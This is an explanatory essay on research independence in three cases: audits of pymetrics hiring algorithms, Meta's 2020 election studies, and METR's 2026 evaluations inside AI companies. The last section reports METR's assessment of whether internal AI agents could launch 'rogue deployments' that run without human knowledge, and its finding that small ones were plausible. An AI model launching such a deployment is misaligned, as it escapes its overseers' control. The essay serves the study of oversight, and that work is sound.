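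Several other explanations could account for some of the 82 positions. The company tested by model, but the 555 models in the later data served 1,746 positions, so a model could meet the rule across all its applicants but fail it at one position. Some clients had customised fairness tests, which the audit's verdict did not cover. Staff could have released a model without testing it properly. The z test checks whether two groups' pass rates differ at all, and the correction for multiple tests reduces false alarms about such differences. Neither tests whether the true ratio is below 0.8. A model with a true ratio of 0.82 could therefore show a ratio of 0.78 in one batch of applicants and count as a failure. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how many positions each explanation accounts for.

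On the study's web page, Bommasani and colleagues are less careful about the difference. They write that earlier studies found little adverse impact because those studies analysed the vendor's data as a whole, and they link to the 2020 audit as the example. That criticism fits the company's own pooled analysis, but the auditors tested one model in depth and read the code for several others, without pooling results from different employers. In the paper itself, Bommasani and colleagues describe the audit more accurately, as one that could not observe outcomes after deployment.

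The later results undermine Wilson and colleagues' argument that pymetrics's retesting limited how much an unrepresentative test group mattered. About 40,000 applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact. The study does not report what pymetrics did about the models for those positions, so the company may have caught and replaced some of them, but retesting did not prevent a substantial number of affected applications. Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the result was surprising because pymetrics had seemed likely to be an example of best practice.

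Neither study settles whether pymetrics or its clients broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well the models predicted job performance, a gap the audit had also left. They also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, or whether human recruiters would have done better or worse.

### Repeated rejection

The 2020 audit examined one model at a time, so it could not show what happens to someone who applies to several employers that use the same vendor. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared a model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, were not recommended for any of them. However many positions people applied to, this rate was higher than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent.

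Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models and obtained usable results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which other researchers had sent invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment did look independent. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in how well they suit a type of job. Some of the extra rejection in the pymetrics data could therefore reflect these differences. Without a measure of applicants' quality, Bommasani and colleagues cannot separate them from the effect of sharing a vendor.

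### New York City's rules on pooling

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit for the use of automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), an audit of pymetrics, appeared less than a week before enforcement began in July 2023. The law goes further than the 2020 audit by requiring auditors to calculate impact ratios for intersectional groups.

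However, the city's instructions permit the pooling that Bommasani and colleagues criticise. In a worked example in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, a vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of it. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether the ratio for any single job fell below 0.8. The city's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that the employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

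An auditor could therefore combine positions A and B and report a ratio of 0.94. The city's requirements are only a minimum, so an auditor could choose to report each position separately. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators make this the normal practice. But many individual positions attract too few applicants from some groups for a meaningful test.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any specific action in response to an audit's findings, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

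### The agreement behind the data

No law required pymetrics to share its records with Bommasani and colleagues, but it did so under a data use agreement. The researchers printed the agreement in an appendix, with names and dates removed, and summarise it as leaving pymetrics "unable to edit, restrict, or veto the research".

The contract largely supports that description. As in the 2020 contract, the company could see any publication 30 days in advance and have the researchers describe its repairs. It could make them delete only confidential information that was in writing and clearly marked as confidential. It had to let them publish enough about the data to report their results completely and accurately. It could request a further delay of up to 30 days to file a patent application.

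The stated purpose of the research was broad enough to allow the test of each position. It covered whether the models favoured or rejected the same people everywhere, along with "various group-level analyses". The auditors in 2020, by contrast, had agreed to a list of exclusions. The printed agreement does not provide for any payment to the university.

pymetrics did keep some power over the work. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have had to stop using the data. The right to publish would have survived, but an unfinished analysis might not have. The researchers also relied on pymetrics to supply the records and run the simulation, and discussed their data cleaning with its staff. They could not pass the data on, and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, so an outsider who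 doubts the results can read their published code but cannot rerun it on the same records.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, or from asking applicants about race at all. pymetrics gave outsiders access twice, and the second study led to headlines about racial disparities. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. Competitors that share no data have no comparable figures published about them, even if their models perform worse. The team therefore wants legislators to consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

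## How independent is research when the company holds the data?

The researchers who studied pymetrics's recommendations used records that the company gave them. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, Meta kept the records, and its own employees prepared them for the academics who led the research. The project began in 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook, and was designed to study how the two platforms affected political attitudes during that year's presidential election. Meta also changed what thousands of consenting users saw in their feeds so that the researchers could measure the effects.

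### Who chose the researchers, and who had the final say

The project grew out of Social Science One, an initiative that builds partnerships between companies and academics. Its founders recommended two professors to Meta, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* (Annenberg School for Communication). Stroud and Tucker then picked 15 more academics. Meta had no veto over their choices, according to the supplement to one of the project's later papers, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But the two professors chose people partly for their earlier involvement with Social Science One. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project, told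 Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that one could argue Meta had already vetted these academics.

Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company and paid for research assistants and similar costs with funding from foundations and universities. Wagner explained that they expected intense scrutiny and wanted no financial stake in the results. However, of the 19 academics whose declarations Appel and colleagues list, nine had previously received a research grant from Meta.

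Staying off Meta's payroll also limited the academics' access to data. Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. This team refused, so Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned raw records into usable tables, and the academics reviewed and approved it. They could therefore find mistakes in the code, but they had little means of finding mistakes in the underlying records. Once the tables were ready, the academics could analyse data without names or other identifying details on Meta's secure system, or watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran an analysis for them. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out the surveys.

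The lead authors, all academics, had the final say over each paper's analysis plan and text. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement from the centre that Tucker co-directs. The company could read finished papers before publication and request changes to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations. It used this right to request revisions to the paper about deceptive networks, to clarify Meta's policies on disabling and deleting accounts. When Facebook announced the project in 2020, it said it would have no veto over publication.

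The researchers also pre-registered their studies. Before analysing the data, they filed their hypotheses, the outcomes they would measure and the statistics they would use with a registry that kept these plans sealed until publication. A study that measures dozens of attitudes will usually find a few that seem to change. Without a plan on file, academics could have built a paper around those few, or Meta's staff could have argued for leaving them out. Pre-registration lets readers see either departure from the plan. It does not prevent a poor choice of question, and it binds only the researchers, so Meta could still change its platforms during the experiments.

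### The feed experiments

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three reported experiments that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, spanning the US election. Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in one of the Facebook experiments, the invitation went to 14.6 million users and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary feed or an altered one, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the feed.

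| Change to the feed | What happened on the platform | What happened to attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic ranking | People spent less time there; on Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil posts fell by 43% | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Political news fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% | No significant change in polarisation; knowledge of the news fell |
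| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Their share of the feed was 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change in any of eight main attitudes |

The last experiment tested the idea that social media traps people in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used one of Meta's classifiers to estimate each user's political leaning. They then ranked posts lower in some participants' feeds if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's leaning. On a typical day, participants with ordinary feeds saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Those with altered feeds saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

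The 23,377 participants in this experiment answered surveys before and after the election. One of the eight main measures was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary around the average.) The study was large enough to detect quite small changes, so its null result is more informative than one from a small sample.

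The result applies to a three-month change in adults who had mostly used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that built up before the experiment began. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect. The participants used Facebook more than most people and were relatively well educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but they could not adjust for whatever else distinguishes the few people who agree to take part.

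The other 2023 paper was an observational study of which political news stories 208 million US users saw. It found that conservative and liberal audiences often saw different ones. Of the widely shared stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals. This finding was less comfortable for Meta than those in the other papers, and it was published on the same day.

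### What the project has published since

In 2023, Meta said 16 papers were planned. Stroud's curriculum vitae (2026) lists nine published and two more in press, almost six years after the election.

For a 2024 paper, the researchers paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election, and compared them with people who left for only one week. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that staying away appeared to reduce both belief in misinformation and knowledge of general news, and to have close to zero effect on polarisation.

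For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a 2025 working paper since published in a journal, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign and replaced them with other ads. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of people. Among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, the researchers found no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including turnout, polarisation and votes for Donald Trump.

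This study illustrates what pre-registration does. Removing the targeted ads seemed to raise Trump's vote, with a p-value of 0.0069, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers tested nine outcomes for each of three treatments, and the result was no longer significant after the multiple-testing correction they had planned in advance. They also noted that removing *all* political ads on Facebook had no such effect, which would be odd if the targeted ones mattered.

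The lack of an effect is less surprising given which ads people saw. Campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations. The average user in the Facebook control group saw about 23 political ads a week. Allcott and colleagues caution that ads might have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in an election that is less polarised and gets less coverage.

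*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) examined sources that repeatedly published misinformation. These sources supplied 1.1% of the content in the median Facebook user's feed, but 23% of users received almost 80% of the exposure. When the researchers removed the sources' posts from some participants' feeds for three months, they detected no change in any of the attitudes or beliefs they measured.

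Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, an online misinformation researcher not involved in the project, points out in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. The paper therefore measured exposure to sources that Meta's system had detected, and any source the system missed counted as trustworthy. The academics had full control over interpreting this measure, but the data came from a process Meta had built for its own purposes.

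### "Independence by permission"

Meta had invited Wagner to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He was neither a paid employee nor a member of the academic team. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings, interviewed people on the project 41 times, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In a commentary in *Science*, he concluded that the team's studies were "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical" and path-breaking, but that the partnership should not serve as a model because it produced "independence by permission". The academics were free to do what they did only because Meta had agreed to it.

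Wagner proposed four conditions for truly independent research on platforms. The company should not be the only source of funding, and researchers should have the raw data, be able to learn from people inside the company, and guide the order of the work. Meta's project failed the first two and only partly met the others. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes a harsher line from his commentary, that independence by permission "is not independent at all". This is in tension with his judgement that the work is trustworthy, unless independence describes who holds the power in an arrangement and trustworthiness describes what the researchers managed to do within it.

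Wagner's evidence concerns decisions made before there were any results, starting with the research agenda. He did not report that anyone at Meta had altered a result. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation or helped people recognise true claims, but Meta refused. The experiments could therefore show the effects of removing or reordering parts of Meta's existing product, but not whether a better design was possible. The project also covered only one country.

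Meta's researchers also influenced the order of the papers. They told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner suggests that this could be read as an attempt to make the project's first big news reassuring. There are also innocent explanations, since the experiments were the quickest studies to analyse and the most likely to interest leading journals. The academics agreed to the plan. The order affected the coverage, and The Atlantic ran the headline "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics".

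The company also decided which data to offer. The lead academics on one *Science* paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta's researchers told them they could not have it. After the journal accepted the paper, an academic remarked that network data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that Meta could have provided some, and that another team on the project was already using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

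It matched what former Meta employees had told Wagner, that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. An academic who asked for the wrong dataset might be told no and never learn that a similar one existed. Wagner did see Meta's researchers offer suggestions freely on questions of method. The auditors of pymetrics also depended on company staff, but they had a smaller product to understand and could read most of the relevant code themselves.

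### Meta's account of the results

When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote about them on the company's website in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. He also said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

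*Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Clegg's first claim is easy to defend but uninformative, because hardly anyone argues that Facebook *alone* causes polarisation. His second claim is much stronger because it covers meaningful effects of any kind, but the experiments had tested only a few changes lasting three months. Clegg did concede that the wider questions were "not fully settled". Wagner's account of the refused designs and data contradicts the claim that the research was fully independent.

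Stroud and Tucker partly limited the company's publicity. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers but held it back after the two objected strongly. The academics had their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. They controlled the text of the papers, but the arrangement gave them no way to correct what the company said about the papers.

The same thing happened after the deactivation study in 2024, when Meta described the findings as consistent with "little impact on key political attitudes". Matthew Gentzkow, a lead author, told NBC News that the study could not show whether social media had caused polarisation over a decade. Hendrix and Barrett argue that leaked internal documents are stronger evidence against the company than the experiments are in its favour. The documents show that staff found ways to reduce polarising content and that executives often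 declined to use them. They are important evidence of how Meta behaved, but they do not measure how much the content changed users' opinions, which is what the experiments tested.

### The emergency changes to the feed

A more technical dispute began in September 2024, when *Science* published a comment on the chronological feed experiment. The original paper, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University, had found that untrustworthy sources took up a 40.9% smaller share of the ordinary algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. (This is equivalent to the 68.8% increase in the table above, but with the chronological feed as the baseline, since 1 ÷ 1.688 is about 0.59.) This seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

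But Meta changed the ordinary feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper had not reported them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between early November 2020 and early March 2021. They argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the original result.

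A rough estimate of the measures' effect assumes that they cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% from 3 November onwards, which was 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the measures, the algorithmic feed would then have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and Meta has not disclosed when most of the changes took effect.

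Guess and his co-authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their conclusions, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. The comparison is valid for that period, because both groups used Facebook during the same weeks. But the general warning did not tell readers that the algorithm was running under emergency settings for more than half the experiment, which they need to know if they want to understand what it normally does. The editors of *Science* did not retract the paper, but they thought the point important enough for an editorial of their own, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts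 on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Accounts differ on how openly Meta discussed the measures with the academics. Meta told the journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the researchers had not talked about them much. Bagchi and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. They offer no evidence that Meta did so, and the unrest after the election gave it an obvious reason to act, but nothing in the project's rules would have prevented such a change.

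Their own check also depended on Meta. They used a dataset about shared links that Meta had released to researchers under a separate agreement and had not updated since 2022. A similar check on a more recent experiment would need another source of data.

### What can anyone learn from one election?

The political scientist Kevin Munger trusts the academics and admires their work, but doubts that they learned much from it. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he calls the experiments "simply beautiful" but asks what anyone can do with the results. He argues that platforms change so quickly that findings about them go out of date before researchers can repeat the study. Instagram moved to a far more algorithmic feed in 2021, before the paper on its 2020 feed had appeared. Munger objects in particular to the deactivation paper's closing claim that it can "inform and constrain" debate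 about social media and democracy, and asks which claims people can no longer make because of it.

Munger also argues, in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, that the experiments looked for effects in the wrong place. In his view, social media mainly influences the people who produce content, such as politicians and news outlets, because they learn from likes and shares what their audience rewards. Changing one reader's feed for three months leaves that influence in place. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a related argument, that randomised experiments rest on assumptions which social media can easily violate when researchers study a whole society. One is that treating one person does not affect another, but participants with a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose own feeds the algorithm had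 ranked.

Stroud and Tucker accept part of this. In the announcement from the Center for Social Media and Politics, they said the experiments had established that the algorithm strongly shapes what people see, and that changing it for a few months is unlikely to change their politics. They did not know why. The experiments might have been too short, the platforms might already have had their effect over many years, or people might get too much of their information elsewhere. They defend the partnership by arguing that the alternatives were worse, because the public distrusts research by a company's own staff and legal obstacles kept outsiders from the data. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the results illustrated the value of making platforms share data with external researchers.

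Munger's question has a modest answer. It is now hard to defend the claim, reasonable before 2023, that switching off reshares or reducing like-minded content for the last months of a US election would noticeably reduce polarisation among users. The long-term influence of social media on parties, journalists and voters is about as uncertain as it was before. In a later article, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger (2024) concludes that governments should regulate social media without waiting for researchers to settle its effects.

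A second round might have helped, but Meta said it had no plans to allow similar research on the 2024 election. In August 2024 it also shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to follow public posts.

### A legal right of access

If the 2020 project's weakness was that it needed Meta's permission, one remedy is to make that permission unnecessary. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram.

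Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The Irish regulator decides on applications for Meta's data because Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants them "vetted researcher" status for that project and sends the company a formal request for the data.

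The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if releasing the data would create serious risks for the security of the service or for confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Under a separate rule, companies must also give qualifying researchers at nonprofit organisations access to data that is already public, without the vetting procedure.

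This would remove several of the powers Wagner described. Meta could not choose the topic, decide which paper came first or turn down a project because the result might embarrass it. But the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures a company takes against them, so a study purely about a US election would not qualify.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, so in late 2026 the procedure is about a year old. Meta's project took almost three years to get from its first experiments to its first papers, so it is early to judge what the procedure will produce. The rules on public data have been in force longer and have already led to disputes. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million,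 partly for obstructing researchers. Bagchi and colleagues had said their hopes for the law depended on proper enforcement.

Companies also still know more than applicants about what data exists. The rules require them to publish an overview of their data, with examples, which should help researchers avoid confusion like that over network data in the 2020 project. But an overview can't replace a helpful engineer, and Article 40 gives researchers no right to question staff. Only regulators can demand an explanation of how a ranking algorithm works.

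The law also does not let researchers change anyone's feed. They can ask for records, including the results of tests a company has already run, but they cannot make it run a new one. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely offer. It discusses one exception, in which researchers reordered posts in people's feeds without the platform's help and found an effect on affective polarisation. This method can rearrange what a platform sends to a volunteer's screen, but it cannot switch off a feature for everyone in a region or show how politicians and news outlets would behave if the platform rewarded different posts.

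## What happens when outside evaluators work inside an AI laboratory?

Article 40 can give researchers a platform's records, but it doesn't entitle them to work in the company's offices or question its engineers. In 2026 several AI companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators some of this access. METR did much of the evaluation work, and it usually publishes the terms of its access with its findings, so readers can follow how those terms changed during the year.

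*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had examined in informal pilots. METR added that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". By late 2026, according to its *Updates*, METR had tested new models from both companies before release, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and spent three weeks at a time studying each company's internal monitoring.

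### Four companies, one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's step-by-step reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

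METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report about all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small corrections and additions in response. No company could veto the public report, which METR considered a real improvement because earlier agreements had required it to submit some of its evaluations for approval.

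A company could also withdraw from the pilot, without anyone announcing it, until it approved the release of its information. Because the private reports came first, a company could presumably read METR's assessment of it and then leave. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies started the pilot besides the four that finished it.

Each company could also redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

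METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This dependence influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases, it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

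A careful author would drop a weak and unimportant claim about anyone. But METR mentions these omissions while explaining how relationships affected its work, which suggests that it may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard. Readers would need to know whether METR also dropped equally weak flattering claims to judge the effect.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. It found that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. Dropping a few marginal claims would probably not change such a broad conclusion. Readers may have lost more from the decision not to compare companies because, as with the pooled figures for pymetrics, an industry-wide finding can hide one company that is doing much worse than the rest.

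A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was true of the pilot, but it becomes less true once a company has publicly promised to let evaluators in, as Anthropic did that September.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 went deeper into a single company and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter model use, and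 METR used them mostly to analyse data.

METR's evaluators reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys. They also had access to Anthropic's internal analyses of how much AI was helping its staff, and its forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented".

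METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the eleven weeks also came before Anthropic announced "employee-like access" on 15 October. The assessment therefore shows what evaluators can learn when a company shares a lot of data with them, but it does little to test employee-like access.

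METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success, about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica cautions that the result may not apply to more complex work.

The main measurement behind the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The calculation compares how fast that number rose in two periods:

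acceleration = yearly growth in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth before then

This came to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so one year at the new pace brought almost as much improvement on the index as two years at the old one. The interval reflects statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR analyzed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

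Adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Inside access strengthened this finding. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders did not have, make that much harder to believe.

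METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. The 80% figure depends more on METR's judgement than the trend in test scores does, so readers have more reason to want to see the evidence for it.

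### What readers could not see

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that the published version was missing most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's right to tell readers about the redactions came from the principles for working with companies that it had published on 14 October. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR also tries to reduce conflicts in its company assessments and discloses any that remain. A company can still remove evidence under these principles, but they make it harder to do so without readers knowing.

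METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said that the table and notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It could not describe some of the missing evidence clearly without revealing the secret.

| Engagement | Company's power over the report | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
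|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | No veto; each company could redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving its release | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part | METR stated that there were none |
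| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, published 5 November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether findings depended significantly on them |

The terms did not improve steadily, since Anthropic had more power over the October review than any company had over the public report from the earlier pilot. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and that they worked only from the company's internal risk report. They expected different terms in future. Until METR's engagements all follow the same rules, readers have to check the terms of each report separately.

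The November redactions also went further than the one in the pymetrics audit. The company removed a description of how it trained its models, but readers could still see most of the tests behind the auditors' verdict. Anthropic removed much of what had persuaded the evaluators, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

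Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, which may be true. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about them. The evaluators may have learned more from the redacted evidence than from the public evidence and still been unable to settle the question.

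METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved in a project are allowed to know about an unreleased model, including which company made it. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means that fewer METR colleagues can look for mistakes.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

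In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. He said Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei considered this the most important step towards verifying any promise to slow AI development. He cited banking as a precedent, because regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

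Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

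The comparison with banking is accurate about where the evaluators work but much weaker on who appoints them, who can remove them and what they can demand.

Anthropic chose METR and set the qualifications for evaluators, which included expertise in testing advanced models and independence. It defined independence as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it. These criteria are sensible, but in banking, a government agency assigns the examiners rather than letting the bank choose them.

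The access also lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The company has made a public promise and, along with others, signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Breaking these promises would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, but Anthropic can still choose whom to cooperate with. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that, in the month of Amodei's essay, the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A bank cannot refuse its supervisors in this way because they have a legal right to examine it.

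Supervisors can also demand documents from a bank and order it to change its practices, while METR can only ask Anthropic to do these things. If Anthropic refuses, METR can tell the public, as far as its confidentiality commitments allow.

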